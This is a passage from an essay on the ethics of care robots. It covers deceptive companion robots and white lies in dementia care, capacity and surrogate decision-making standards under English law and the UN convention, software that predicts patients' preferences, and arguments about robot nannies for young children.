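Sparrow and Sparrow have another argument, which would apply even if no home cut its staff. They claim that a companion robot makes someone feel cared for only because she believes, perhaps unconsciously, that it cares about her. That belief is false. Most of us want to have friends, not just to believe we have them. The philosopher Robert Nozick used a thought experiment to argue that, for the same reason, few people would exchange their lives for a convincing simulation of a better one. So the robot doesn't give her what she wants, and whoever provided it to make her believe that it cares has manipulated her, even if they did it to make her happy.

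Sparrow later relied on an objective list, but this argument works on the second account of welfare because it appeals to what people want to be true. It is therefore harder to dismiss as imposing somebody else's values.

Sparrow and Sparrow's argument is weaker on the question of harm. They say that the robot harms the person, but if she wants a friend and has none, her wish is unmet with or without the robot. They think she is worse off because people with false beliefs about the world can't act to get what they want. This is a serious harm to a lonely widower of 75 who could join a club, since a companion that convinces him he already has a friend may stop him from looking for one. A woman with advanced dementia who can't go out and make friends loses much less. The robot may give her some pleasure and deprive her of very little, provided that people keep visiting her.

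The starting claim is also doubtful. A grandmother can enjoy a puppet show without believing that the puppets are alive, and she can probably enjoy a robot seal the same way. Sparrow and Sparrow admit this possibility in a footnote, but compare it to an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant and a poor substitute for human contact. They seem to underrate how people respond to things they know are machines. *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a field study of emotional deception, reports interviews with older people who had used a Pepper robot. Four said they would miss it, even though the researchers had already debriefed them, and two of those four had scored low on attachment to it. These people didn't need to be fooled to care whether the robot was there. The numbers are tiny, though, and missing a robot isn't the same as benefiting from one. Studies of whether companion robots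 reduce loneliness have had mixed results.

Coeckelbergh challenges the argument on different grounds, by denying that good care always excludes illusion. Carers often treat someone with a cognitive impairment as if he were fully able to decide for himself, offering him choices and deferring to his answers. Coeckelbergh calls this a kind of deception and thinks it should perhaps be the default. He also notes that toys are designed to deceive and that we give them to children without much worry. He would allow carers to give a robot pet to someone who takes it for an animal, if it encourages her to interact with people and perhaps gives her some happy moments, but only carefully and sparingly. His main worry is disengagement, meaning that technology can weaken people's ties to the things and people around them.

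Coeckelbergh's comparison with toys shows less than he wants, because most children know that a teddy bear is a toy, while the woman with the robot pet doesn't know that about her pet. He also suggests that future generations won't experience robots as deceptive, because they will have lived with digital devices all their lives. That may be true of people whose minds are intact, but a retired programmer with dementia could still mistake a talking machine for his wife.

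### Harmless and harmful deception

Deception is better judged by what a false belief leads people to do than by whether anyone intended to deceive. Few robot makers intend to deceive, but a false belief can do the same damage without that intent. For example, the maker of a baby doll does not plan to mislead anyone, yet a woman with dementia may still try to feed the doll.

If a resident thinks a robot seal is alive and calms down when she strokes it, the belief probably does her no harm. But she may be harmed if she turns away from her friends because she prefers the seal, tells a talking companion secrets that its maker collects, or buys something because the companion recommended it. Children may also bond with machines in ways that do them more harm.

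The people around her can also be deceived, and their mistake may harm her more than her own. A son who thinks the robot is keeping his mother company may visit less often. A nurse who overestimates what the robot understands may leave it in charge of someone it can't keep safe. Both can happen even if she isn't deceived about the robot.

This test won't satisfy anyone who agrees with Sparrow and Sparrow that the false belief is itself a harm. But a designer can check whether it is met, because a care home can count visits before and after the robot arrives.

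### White lies in dementia care

Human carers often lie to people with dementia, and many believe they have to. If a man asks where his mother is and a nurse tells him she died thirty years ago, he may grieve as if hearing it for the first time, forget, and ask again an hour later. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, explain that guidance for carers changes as the illness progresses. In early dementia, carers often remind the person of the date, the place and who everybody is. Later, such reminders can cause distress, and carers turn to "therapeutic lying", or lying for the person's benefit. One example in the paper is answering a question about a dead parent with "they'll come tomorrow".

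For *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* (Murray, Thompson and colleagues, 2024), the lead researcher worked shifts as a nurse on two hospital wards in the north-east of England for people with moderate to severe dementia. In 338 hours she recorded 250 lies by 63 members of staff, or about one every 80 minutes. This count includes anything short of the whole truth, even calling a patient "pet". But the most common type was the blatant lie, a plain falsehood that staff volunteered, and none of the blatant lies was in a care plan.

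The effect of these lies depended less on the words than on how staff said them and why. When one patient called out for their mother, a healthcare assistant replied warmly that she was at home and fine, and the patient was satisfied. A nurse who wanted to finish her medicine round told another patient, with obvious irritation, that the patient's daughter had rung to say she must take her painkillers. The patient let the nurse put the tablets in her mouth and later spat them out. In one of the few planned untruths, staff called a former ship's chief engineer "Boss", as his crew had, and he responded well. The researcher judged her colleagues' motives herself, and they knew she was recording them, so the evidence for this pattern is only suggestive.

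*Care That Matters* describes a similar case in a nursing home, where a confused widow got dressed and tried to leave to find her husband. A staff member told her he was with their son at the cottage. Opponents of such lies regard them as a betrayal of trust or even a form of abuse, according to *The use of therapeutic untruths by learning disability nursing students*.

The three accounts of welfare disagree about the widow less than one might expect. A hedonist favours the lie, if it works. The widow's desire for her husband favours neither option, because neither the lie nor the truth can bring him back. The truth would normally help her rebuild her life without him, but it can't if she forgets it the same day. Even recognition may favour the lie, because the carer has to know about the son and the cottage to tell it. The strongest objection to the lie is that it can end the conversation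 too soon. She may be asking for her husband because she is frightened or lonely, and a carer who says he is at the cottage and walks off does nothing about that.

Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020), in *To Lie or Not to Lie*, discussed lying with focus groups of 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. All found deliberate lying with an intention to deceive unacceptable, but they accepted a "good lie" or "white lie" in certain circumstances. Taken literally, these views are inconsistent, since a white lie is also deliberate and meant to deceive. The participants were probably distinguishing lies told for the person's sake from lies told for the carer's convenience.

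That distinction is hard to build into a robot. Cox and colleagues report that some deceptions in care homes happen because there are too few staff, and they think these would be less acceptable from a robot. In Norwegian nursing homes, for example, staff sometimes seated residents in chairs too deep and low for them to get out of. A robot would also have to judge whether a particular person is better off with the truth that day, and vary its story, because a lie tends to lose its effect when repeated. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, whom they cite, would permit a robot to lie only if the lie is in the patient's best interests, increases the patient's autonomy, does no harm and is transparent. "He's at the cottage" could be transparent to the widow's family, but it is hard to see how it could be transparent to her.

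A machine might have one advantage here, because someone could write its permitted lies into the care plan in advance, as the ward did with "Boss". Relatives could then object to the lies, and staff could check whether they still worked. A robot that used a language model to make up its own lies would lose that advantage, and Cox and colleagues leave open whether robots should be allowed to do this.

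### What people say they would accept

Sparrow and Sparrow propose to settle the ethics of care robots by asking older people. They want a deliberative poll, in which a representative group hears from experts on both sides and compares robots with real alternatives, such as better-funded human care. They predict that the participants would reject most of the proposed uses.

The nearest thing to an answer on deception is an online survey from June 2020. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) analysed responses from 825 American adults aged 25 to 88. The researchers asked them to imagine that they had dementia and that their main carer let them believe an artificial companion was human.

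| Comfort with the deception | Under 65 | 65 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uncomfortable | 35.7% | 48.9% | 43.6% |
| Somewhat uncomfortable | 28.0% | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| Somewhat comfortable | 24.5% | 20.2% | 21.9% |
| Very comfortable | 11.8% | 6.9% | 8.8% |

In the whole sample, 69.3% were uncomfortable with the deception, as were about 73% of those aged 65 and over. People who were highly confident with computers were more comfortable with it, which slightly supports Coeckelbergh's prediction about future generations. A history of memory problems made no significant difference. Asked whether a talking companion would make them feel less lonely, 68.7% said it definitely or probably would not.

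*Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, a survey of younger adults, suggests less concern. Only 20 of its 67 participants raised any ethical concern, and those who did mentioned deception and reduced human contact most often. But the survey used an open question, which shows what is already on people's minds, whereas Berridge and colleagues asked about a specific deception. That deception was also extreme. Someone who would hate to mistake a machine for a person might not mind mistaking a robot cat for a real one, or half believing that it was fond of her.

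The sample was about 95% white, unusually well educated and used to technology, and the researchers note that the participants were not living with dementia. Several wrote that they couldn't predict how they would feel, and 16 thought that if they had dementia they would have no opinion or wouldn't care. A woman who answered "very uncomfortable" in 2020 may now have dementia and look forward every morning to a talking companion that she takes for a friend. Her carer would then have to decide whether her 2020 answer still counts.

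## Deciding for adults who cannot decide for themselves

The woman's carer should first find out whether she can still decide about the companion herself, before weighing her 2020 answer against her present enjoyment. If she can, the old answer hardly matters, because people are free to change their minds. If she can't, someone else has to decide for her and needs a standard for doing so.

### Capacity for one decision at one time

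Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, though families often talk as if a person either has capacity or has lost it. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity in a matter if, at "the material time", an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision by any means.

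A care home resident with diabetes and moderate dementia may be able to choose her lunch but not manage her insulin. Suppose a care assistant shows her two plates at noon and she points to the fish. She has understood the options, remembered them long enough to choose, and made her choice known. The Act expressly accepts that someone with a short memory may still be able to decide. To manage her insulin, she would have to read her blood sugar, allow for how much lunch she ate, and remember in the evening whether she had already injected. She can't remember that, and a second dose could kill her. *Making decisions in someone's best interests*, a guide from the British charity Compassion in Dying, gives a similar example of someone with advanced dementia who can decide what to eat that day but not whether to refuse resuscitation.

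Capacity also comes and goes. A resident may be able to follow a conversation about changing rooms at ten in the morning but not at seven in the evening. If the decision can wait, her carer should ask her in the morning.

The Act's opening principles make it hard to take a decision away from someone. Carers must assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise. They must take all practicable steps to help the person decide before treating them as unable to, and they can't treat an unwise choice as proof of incapacity. A care system with a single box for "lacks capacity" in each resident's profile would break most of these rules. Somebody would tick the box because a resident couldn't make decisions about her insulin, and the robot that brings her meals would stop asking what she wanted for lunch.

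The decision-maker is often quite junior. Medical Protection's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide for doctors, explains that the decision-maker is likely to be the day-to-day carer, the clinician who carries out the treatment, or someone with formal authority such as an attorney. To have the Act's protection, whoever acts must reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity in the matter and that the act is in the person's best interests, and somebody must still hold those beliefs when a robot does a task such as carrying a tray.

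### Three standards

The *best interests* standard requires the decision-maker to choose what would be best for the person, all things considered. Parliament left the term undefined because, according to the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, it has to cover a wide range of decisions. Section 4 instead lists steps to follow. The decision-maker must consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and when, and must involve the person as far as practicable. The decision-maker must also consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, particularly anything the person wrote while they had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced them. Carers and anyone the person named must be consulted where that is practicable and appropriate. The Act does not assign weights to these factors, so two conscientious people could follow every step,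 reach opposite conclusions and both comply.

Under *substituted judgement*, the decision-maker tries to choose what the person would have chosen if able. In *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, a paper for the US President's Council on Bioethics, Dresser (2004) follows a New Jersey court in defining this as what the patient would decide if "miraculously lucid for an interval" and aware that her condition was irreversible. The evidence is the patient's general values, religious beliefs and attitude to medical care.

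American lawyers use "best interests" more narrowly than English lawyers do. Dresser describes it as an objective test for cases where the evidence of someone's past values is ambiguous or missing. The decision-maker uses community norms to weigh benefits and burdens such as pleasure and pain, and most authorities regard the test as a last resort. English law counts a resident's lifelong beliefs as part of her best interests, whereas American law considers them under substituted judgement, the test it applies first.

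Both standards are open to abuse. Critics of substituted judgement say that relatives can pass off their own wishes as the patient's. The objective test requires healthy people to judge how good an ill person's life is, and Dresser reports evidence that family members underestimate it.

The third standard comes from disability rights. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities monitors the UN disability convention, and its *General comment No. 1* (2014) interprets the convention's right to equal recognition before the law. It rejects best interests as a standard for adults, although the convention keeps it as a primary consideration for disabled children. Under this standard, carers should find out what the person wants and support them in acting on it. If that proves impracticable after significant efforts, carers should follow the *best interpretation of the person's will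 and preferences*.

The committee also rejects the capacity test. It argues that assessors apply the test to disabled people in a discriminatory way and presume to know the inner workings of someone else's mind. The first complaint has some merit, since nobody assesses the capacity of a healthy man who overeats. The committee would instead offer everyone support, such as a trusted helper, plain language or an interpreter for someone whose way of communicating very few people understand. It also insists on a right to take risks and make mistakes.

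Someone has to decide tonight whether to give insulin to a woman who no longer knows what it is. She may have strong preferences about needles and none about diabetes. A supporter who works out what she would want for her diabetes is very close to making a substituted judgement. Skowron, of York Law School, complains that the committee has given little guidance on what "best interpretation" means, and warns against reading "best" as "true". In Skowron's view, the best interpretation of someone's wishes need not be the one that most accurately reports what is in her head.

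Governments have responded to the committee in very different ways, and some legal scholars think its demands have discouraged reform. The committee has not softened those demands, and in 2025 it urged North Korea to abolish guardianship and all forms of substituted decision-making (International Disability Alliance, 2025). As of April 2026, the English Act still used the best-interests standard.

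### Dworkin and Dresser on Margo

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no particular order. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) repeats his description of her as "one of the happiest people I have known". The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still competent, had signed an advance directive (an instruction for her future care) refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

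Dworkin thought her carers should follow the directive, and he gave two arguments. He had already developed the first, about autonomy, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986). People usually know what is good for them, but that can't be the only reason we respect their choices, because we also let people smoke who think they shouldn't. Dworkin concluded that autonomy matters because it lets each of us shape a life according to our own values. Someone with serious dementia has lost the general ability to do that, so on his view her present choices don't bind anyone, though they may still be evidence of what would make her comfortable. Her earlier choices keep their authority, which he called *precedent autonomy*.

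He supported it with variations on one case. A Jehovah's Witness signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one.

- He needs blood and, in his right mind, begs for it. The doctors should give it to him, because he has made a new decision.
- The accident that made him need blood has also temporarily deranged him, and he demands it. If he would be appalled on recovering, giving it to him violates his autonomy.
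- He begs for it in his right mind, but everyone knows he will be appalled tomorrow. The doctors should still give it to him.

He would regret the transfusion in both of the last two cases, so regret can't explain why they differ. Dworkin thinks they differ because only someone with the capacity for autonomy can cancel an earlier decision. If so, Margo's directive stands, however happy she is, because she lost that capacity before she could change her mind. Dworkin admits that this is austere and that we might be unable to refuse someone who pleaded for her life, but he thinks giving in would violate her autonomy.

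The step from the deranged man to Margo is the weakest part of the argument. He will get his faith back when he recovers and will then have to live with what the doctors did, whereas Margo will never again hold the values behind her directive. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues on similar lines that respecting someone's autonomy means honouring only the desires that person still has.

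Dworkin's second argument is that following the directive is better for Margo. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he divided interests into two kinds. People satisfy *experiential interests* by having experiences, and *Eudaimonia and well-being* gives the examples of eating when hungry and feeling a heater on a cold day. *Critical interests* concern the plans and values that shape a life. The two can conflict, as when keeping up a friendship is painful but still makes a life better. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* explains that Dworkin held that people with severe dementia still have critical interests but can no longer judge them, so carers must use the judgement the person made when competent. He also held that critical interests matter more than experiential ones. On this view, Margo's daily pleasure in painting counts for less than her earlier conviction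 about how her life should end.

The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied to him in *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) that carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* describes her alternative as assessing the interests the patient has now. Privacy and dignity matter a great deal to most competent people, but they may no longer affect the well-being of someone who can't appreciate them. Letting Margo die for the sake of such values would then harm her and benefit nobody who still holds them.

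Dresser (2018) adds in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* that people are often poorly equipped to write advance directives. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how much an illness or injury would reduce their well-being. Patients with dementia often adapt to a life they would once have dreaded, and many forget the values behind their instructions.

This is strong evidence against a directive that rests on a prediction, such as "I would be miserable", but much weaker evidence against one that rests on a value. Someone who writes that she doesn't want her family to remember her as confused may still expect to be cheerful. The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia* raises a related objection, first made by the legal scholar Nancy Rhoden, that attending only to the present patient treats her as though she had never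 been competent.

The philosopher Jaworska disputes a premise in each of Dworkin's arguments. She questions whether people with dementia have lost the capacity for autonomy, and she answers his argument about well-being by arguing that they can still form critical interests. For example, a resident who insists on laying the tables because visitors ought to feel welcome is acting on a value, even if she forgets the visitors' names. If Jaworska is right, carers often have to compare a person's old values with her new ones, rather than with mere pleasures.

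This dispute does not arise in most care, because Dworkin's precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision about the circumstances the person is now in. He accepts that most people with dementia have made no such decision, and a reply to an online survey about companion robots would hardly count as one. Dresser adds that relatively few patients have directives and that most of those directives only name someone to decide. When a directive is vague, Barzun (2023), in *Alzheimer's, Advance Directives, and Interpretive Authority*, would let the person named in it take a fresh look at the patient's life as a whole, including how her character since the dementia adds to or detracts from that life.

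### A vegetarian asks for meat

Suppose a retired bus driver with dementia has been a vegetarian all his life because he thinks it is wrong to kill animals. A robot takes orders and serves meals in the dining room. One lunchtime the man sees his neighbour's pork sausages and asks for some.

He may well have capacity for this decision. If a care assistant tells him in simple words that the sausages are made from a pig, and he replies that he knows and that they smell lovely, he has changed his mind and the robot should bring him one. An out-of-character request doesn't prove that he lacks capacity under the Act. Dworkin suggests, more tentatively, that choices radically at odds with someone's earlier values may be a sign of lost capacity for autonomy. A care home that applied this idea to lunch would let a vegetarian choose anything except meat, because it would treat a request for meat as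 a sign that he had lost capacity.

Suppose instead that he can't connect the sausage with an animal, however the assistant explains it, and wants what his neighbour is having. Under substituted judgement, the question is what he would say if he were lucid for a moment. He would probably refuse the sausage, but he might say that if he no longer knows what it is, he might as well enjoy it. His daughter may know which answer is more like him. His reasons for giving up meat matter too. If he did it for his cholesterol, he might see little point in abstaining at 88.

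Dworkin's argument from precedent autonomy doesn't apply here, because a lifelong habit is not a decision about what to do if the man gets dementia and asks for sausages. Dworkin's argument from critical interests does apply, and the man's interest in not eating animals favours refusing him. Dresser's approach favours serving him the sausages, provided he enjoys the meal and isn't upset afterwards.

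Under the English standard, whoever decides must consider both his old belief and his present wish. They would talk to his daughter and could reasonably decide either way. They would probably try a meatless sausage first, since that might satisfy both the belief and the wish.

The UN standard favours serving him the meat. The committee reserves "best interpretation" for cases where nobody can establish what the person wants, and he has just said what he wants. But "will and preferences" could cover both a lifelong conviction and a momentary wish, and the committee doesn't rank them. It also supports advance planning, and holds that the person should decide when a directive takes effect and when it stops. If he had written "no meat from the day I move into a home, even if I ask for it", the committee might have to put that directive ahead of his current request. However, it describes such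 plans as being for times when people may be unable to communicate their wishes, and he is communicating his clearly.

The instructions to the robot therefore differ.

| Standard | When he asks for the sausage | What would change the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted judgement | Offer a meatless dish and never bring meat | Evidence that he would have made an exception, or that his reasons weren't moral |
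| Best interests (England) | Offer a meatless sausage and call the decision-maker if he asks again | Distress when he goes without, or new information from his daughter |
| Will and preferences | Tell him plainly what it is, then bring it if he still wants it | A directive that covers this situation, or signs that someone is pressing him to eat meat |

A designer who enters "vegetarian" as a dietary restriction, next to "allergic to nuts", has chosen the first row, probably without realising there was a choice. The second row seems the most sensible of the three for this man, because somebody has to find out why he was a vegetarian. It also requires the most staff time, which a home may have bought the robot to save.

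### Software that predicts what someone would choose

Substituted judgement is a kind of prediction, so researchers in medical ethics have proposed using software to help. A *patient preference predictor* is a statistical model that estimates what a patient would choose, based on facts such as age and religion and on what similar people say they would choose. A more personal proposal is to train a language model on a person's own writings, such as emails and letters, and ask it what that person would have wanted.

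Using a model is appealing because, unlike some relatives, it doesn't stand to inherit from the person and isn't exhausted by months of caring for them. It could also help people who have no relatives to ask.

To measure accuracy, researchers can ask people who still have capacity what they would want in an imagined situation, then compare their answers with the guesses of the model and of their relatives. This comparison can mislead when most people would make the same choice. Suppose 80 out of 100 residents would refuse a feeding tube and 20 would want one. A model that always predicts refusal is right 80% of the time. If the relatives guess correctly for 60 of the 80 and 15 of the 20, they are right 75% of the time. The model is more accurate overall, but it is wrong about every resident who wants the tube, while the relatives are wrong about only 5 of them. If a resident would die because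 of a wrong refusal, relying on the relatives is much safer. A model trained on a person's own letters is supposed to identify those 20, so a test should report how often it does.

An accurate model would also repeat people's mistakes. Such a test scores the model against a healthy person's forecast about living with an illness, and Dresser says people get these forecasts wrong. If residents overestimate how miserable they would be with dementia, a model that matched their answers every time would overestimate it too.

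Letters and emails have another bias, because most people with dementia eventually stop writing. The bus driver may have left fifty years of messages about animals and nothing from the two years in which lunch has become what he most looks forward to. The court's imaginary lucid patient knows what her present life is like, but a model trained on his letters would have no information about the lunches unless someone supplied it.

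Dworkin wrote long before such models existed, but he objected to the kind of inference they make. In his view, showing that a choice would fit someone's former habits better than the alternative isn't enough, because autonomy means constructing one's own life. When other people choose what seems most consistent with a person's character, they are constructing that person's life for them. Even a correct prediction therefore lacks the authority of the person's own decision. But Dworkin allows that such speculation can help to show what is in a person's best interests.

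Software has a similarly modest role in English law. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, people can appoint an attorney to make welfare decisions for them if they lose capacity, but the attorney must be an individual aged at least 18. A trust corporation can manage someone's money but can't make welfare decisions. A carer could treat a model's output as evidence of the person's beliefs and values, but would still have to make the decision. The UN committee would object to a model that decided for someone. It might accept one that helped someone express themselves, as long as they could stop using it at any time, because the committee counts unconventional methods of communication as a form of support.

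A model that writes in someone's own style could also make other people's judgement look like that person's choice. This already happens with paper documents. Dresser cites studies of nursing homes that let relatives sign "advance directives" for residents who had lost capacity, and calls it disingenuous to classify a family's decision as one. Whoever chooses which of a person's letters to train a model on can do much the same thing, and the result may be more persuasive because it sounds like that person.

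Software that found a letter in which the bus driver explained why he didn't eat meat would be more useful than software that stated what he wanted for lunch. His daughter could read the letter, see that he wrote it in 1974, and say whether his views had softened since.

### What the specification has to record

If the robot is to serve the bus driver, somebody has to turn all this into an entry it can act on. Under the English standard it might look like this:

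| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to serve him meat. He chooses everything else on the menu himself. |
| Capacity | He could not connect sausages with animals on 3 March at lunch, or on 5 March in the morning, with pictures. |
| Whose judgement | His daughter, who is his attorney for welfare, after talking to the care assistant who knows him best. |
| Evidence | His letter of 1974. He has asked for meat four times. He ate the meatless sausage happily twice and pushed it away twice. |
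| Instruction | Offer the meatless sausage. If he refuses it and asks again, call the senior carer. |
| Review | In four weeks, or sooner if he is upset at meals or seems to understand what meat is. |

Stating the decision narrowly stops a finding about sausages from being applied to the rest of his diet, or to his money. Naming the daughter, rather than "the system" or "the care plan", gives staff someone to argue with if they think she is wrong. The evidence lets a carer see which facts the instruction depends on and notice when one of them has changed.

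Designers are most likely to leave out the review date, because a robot works well without one. The Act requires a decision-maker to ask whether the person is likely to regain capacity and when, and the answer affects how soon to review the decision. Someone confused by an infection may need a review within days, and someone with slowly advancing dementia within a month or two. A review might have caught that the man in the nursing home inspections was still taking a higher dose of antipsychotic after he had recovered from pneumonia.

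## What children need from a carer

The parents of a two-year-old have no equivalent of the 1974 letter that the bus driver's daughter could read, because their child has never held a considered view about how her life should go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Children's Rights* explains that it is hard to say what an adult in a temporary coma would choose, and harder to say what a child would choose, because the child has not yet been able to make such choices.

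An adult's approval of her own childhood is weak evidence that her carers chose well, because her values depend on how they brought her up. A girl whose parents take her to violin lessons from the age of four may be grateful for them at thirty, but if they had taken her swimming instead, she might be just as grateful for that. The problem is much smaller in a nursing home, because a resident of 85 formed most of her values long before a robot began caring for her.

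The harm from mistakes in a child's care can also last much longer, since what her carers do affects the rest of her life and often cannot be undone.

### The open future

In 1980 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a way to protect the adult a child will become without guessing what she will want. Millum explains in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* that Feinberg noticed adults have some rights that a child can't yet use, such as the right to choose a religion. Others must hold these rights in trust for her, and can violate them before she is able to use them. For example, anyone who cut off a two-month-old baby's legs would already have violated his right to walk down the pavement, even though he can't walk yet. Feinberg called this set of rights the child's *right to an open future*.

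It is less clear how open a child's future must be. On a strong reading, carers must protect every option that the child might permissibly choose as an adult. This is hard to believe, because intensive musical training closes off other careers, and no child is worse off for not learning every instrument. On a moderate reading, carers need only provide a reasonable range of skills and options. On a weak reading, they need only protect the child's capacities, such as the ability to make her own decisions.

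Millum argues that Feinberg's reasoning doesn't establish even the moderate reading. Cutting off a baby's legs is already wrong because of what it does to his body now, so the example can't show that we also owe him future options. And even though it will be wrong to choose a woman's career for her when she is thirty, it may not be wrong to influence it when she is three. Respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides now, and at three she has no autonomy to respect. Millum concludes that carers need some other reason for saying which options matter, and that once they have one, the right to an open future adds nothing.

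This criticism weakens Feinberg's right as a guide to schooling or music lessons, but much less as a guide to robot care. Hardly anyone disputes that a child should grow up able to trust people, calm herself down and make up her own mind. Care by machines would be wrong on all three readings if it damaged those abilities. But the right would give her parents very little guidance if such care only made her more likely to become an engineer than a florist.

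### A child's best interests

A carer cannot preserve choices for the adulthood of a six-year-old with a terminal illness, but it still matters whether she is in pain and has someone to play with today. The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) also covers her. Article 3 makes the best interests of the child "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children, whether taken by welfare institutions, courts, officials or lawmakers. Most countries have ratified the convention, though the United States has not.

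The drafters debated whether to make the child's interests a *paramount* consideration, which would override all others, or *a primary* one, which can rank equally with others. They chose the weaker version, which seems right, since parents have interests too. A mother who puts her baby in a bouncing chair so that she can shower isn't doing the best possible thing for him during those ten minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that no adult should have to sacrifice her own welfare for her child's, and that we should do a great deal for children but need not do everything we could. A machine that helps with a child therefore doesn't have to outdo the best available parent, but it must leave the child with enough care from someone.

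What counts as enough will vary between children. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the convention, reads Article 3 as giving the child a right to have their interests *assessed* as well as taken into account. An adult who knows the child has to make that assessment, because a label that reads "ages three to eight" can't replace it. According to GlobalChild's *Article 3*, the convention also requires institutions that care for children to meet official standards, including standards for the number and suitability of their staff and for competent supervision. A nursery that replaced half its staff with robots would have to explain how it still met those standards.

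### The case against robot nannies

Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, set out in 2010 the case against robots as main carers for babies and children up to about five. It goes roughly like this:

1. Robots will be able to keep a young child safe, and meet her physical needs, for hours at a time.
2. Some parents will therefore leave children with them every day, and the law will do little to stop it.
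3. The children will believe that they have a relationship with the robot.
4. A young child needs a carer who grasps why she is upset and responds to the cause, which robots can't do.
5. Children who get too little of this kind of care can suffer serious emotional harm.

If all this is true, regular and nearly exclusive care by a robot could damage a child even if she never got a bruise.

The physical side of care already looked feasible in 2010. PaPeRo, a robot made by the Japanese firm NEC, could locate several children at once by the ultrasonic tags they wore, and sent pictures of them to a parent's phone. To free the parent from watching the pictures, a robot would have to deal with danger by itself and, sooner or later, restrain the child. Few people would object if it stopped her from running into traffic or took matches from her. But Sharkey and Sharkey also imagine a robot that confiscates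 her doughnuts to prevent obesity. They doubt that a robot's sensors and classifications can be trusted to decide what is dangerous. The robot's objective matters too. If its maker scores it on bruises, it will stop her from climbing, and she won't learn how. The system that minimised falls kept a nursing home resident indoors for the same reason.

They cite a British case in which a couple left their 16-month-old alone at home for up to three hours, on about three occasions, while they went to work. The child came to no physical harm, but both parents received two-year sentences. If the parents had been in the next room with a baby monitor, a prosecution would have been very unlikely. A robot that watches the child and can call the parents home falls between these two situations. Emotional harm is difficult to prove in court because it has many other possible causes.

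The evidence that children bond with robots is extensive but hard to interpret. Tanaka and colleagues put QRIO, a small humanoid, in a day care centre for five months, and toddlers hugged and touched it more than they did a teddy bear. Kahn and colleagues gave preschoolers a stuffed dog and AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The children described the two in much the same terms, but mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO 39 times. When Kismet, a robot head at MIT, failed to talk to children aged 5 to 13, they said it was deaf, shy or asleep.

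These children clearly didn't treat the robots as ordinary toys, but a child may be gentle with a robot dog because it moves and makes her nervous. Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge that robotics researchers use words like "bonding" more loosely than psychologists do. They find the illusion itself no more objectionable than a puppet show, but think it becomes harmful when it draws a child into a false relationship or leads her parents to overestimate the robot.

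In psychology, *attachment* is a young child's lasting bond with a particular carer, to whom the child turns for safety. It tends to be secure when the carer notices the child's signals and responds to them promptly and appropriately. Much of the fourth premise depends on what "appropriately" means. The robot QRIO giggled when a toddler patted its head, a prompt response that toddlers enjoyed. But a child who cries over a lost toy may really be upset because her parents argued the night before, and "cheer up" would then be the wrong thing to say.

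One experiment shows how much a small child relies on a carer's judgement. Researchers placed ten-month-olds at the edge of an apparent drop safely covered by a clear panel, with an attractive toy on the other side. The babies crawled across if their mothers smiled and nodded, and backed away if their mothers looked frightened. It is easy to build a robot that smiles and nods, but a robot carer would also have to assess correctly which drops are safe for the particular baby.

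The claim that robots can't understand the cause of a child's distress is more out of date than the other claims. One of the robots that Sharkey and Sharkey reviewed could respond to 1,000 words of voice commands, whereas a current language model can suggest half a dozen plausible reasons why a four-year-old is crying. If she is crying because of an argument and the model was running when it happened, it might suggest the right reason. It would still have to choose the right response for this particular child, and keep doing so for years as she changes.

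Sharkey and Sharkey limit their conclusion to heavy use. They think a couple of hours a day with a robot is unlikely to do more harm than watching television, provided adults are careful about what the robot may do. They admit that nobody knows whether the harm increases steadily as use rises from there to near-exclusive care. Studies of human childcare suggest it might. Dettling and colleagues measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in children aged three to five. Children with a focused and responsive childminder had levels similar to those of children at home with their mothers, while levels rose in group settings where each child got less attention.

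### Evidence from Romanian institutions

It would be unethical to leave infants with robots for years to study the effects, so the evidence about severe neglect comes from elsewhere. Researchers in the Bucharest Early Intervention Project randomly assigned young children living in Romanian institutions either to move to foster families or to stay. Sharkey and Sharkey report that the institutionalised children's intellectual performance was far below that of children who grew up with their own families, at a level that doctors then called borderline mental retardation.

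Children weren't randomly assigned to institutions or to their original families, so those two groups may also differ in health or background. The comparison between fostered and institutionalised children is stronger evidence because only chance decided who moved to a foster family. *Cognitive recovery in socially deprived young children* (Nelson and colleagues, 2007) reports that comparison and the cognitive benefit of moving to a family.

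The study supports the general claim that the kind of care a young child gets affects how her mind develops, even when an institution keeps her alive and fed. It bears on robot care only by analogy, because it compared two kinds of human care. Institutions that provide very little human contact are likely to be short of conversation, play and much else, so the result can't show which shortage harmed the children. A robot that talked and played all day might make up for some of these shortages, and most children with a robot would also see their parents in the evening.

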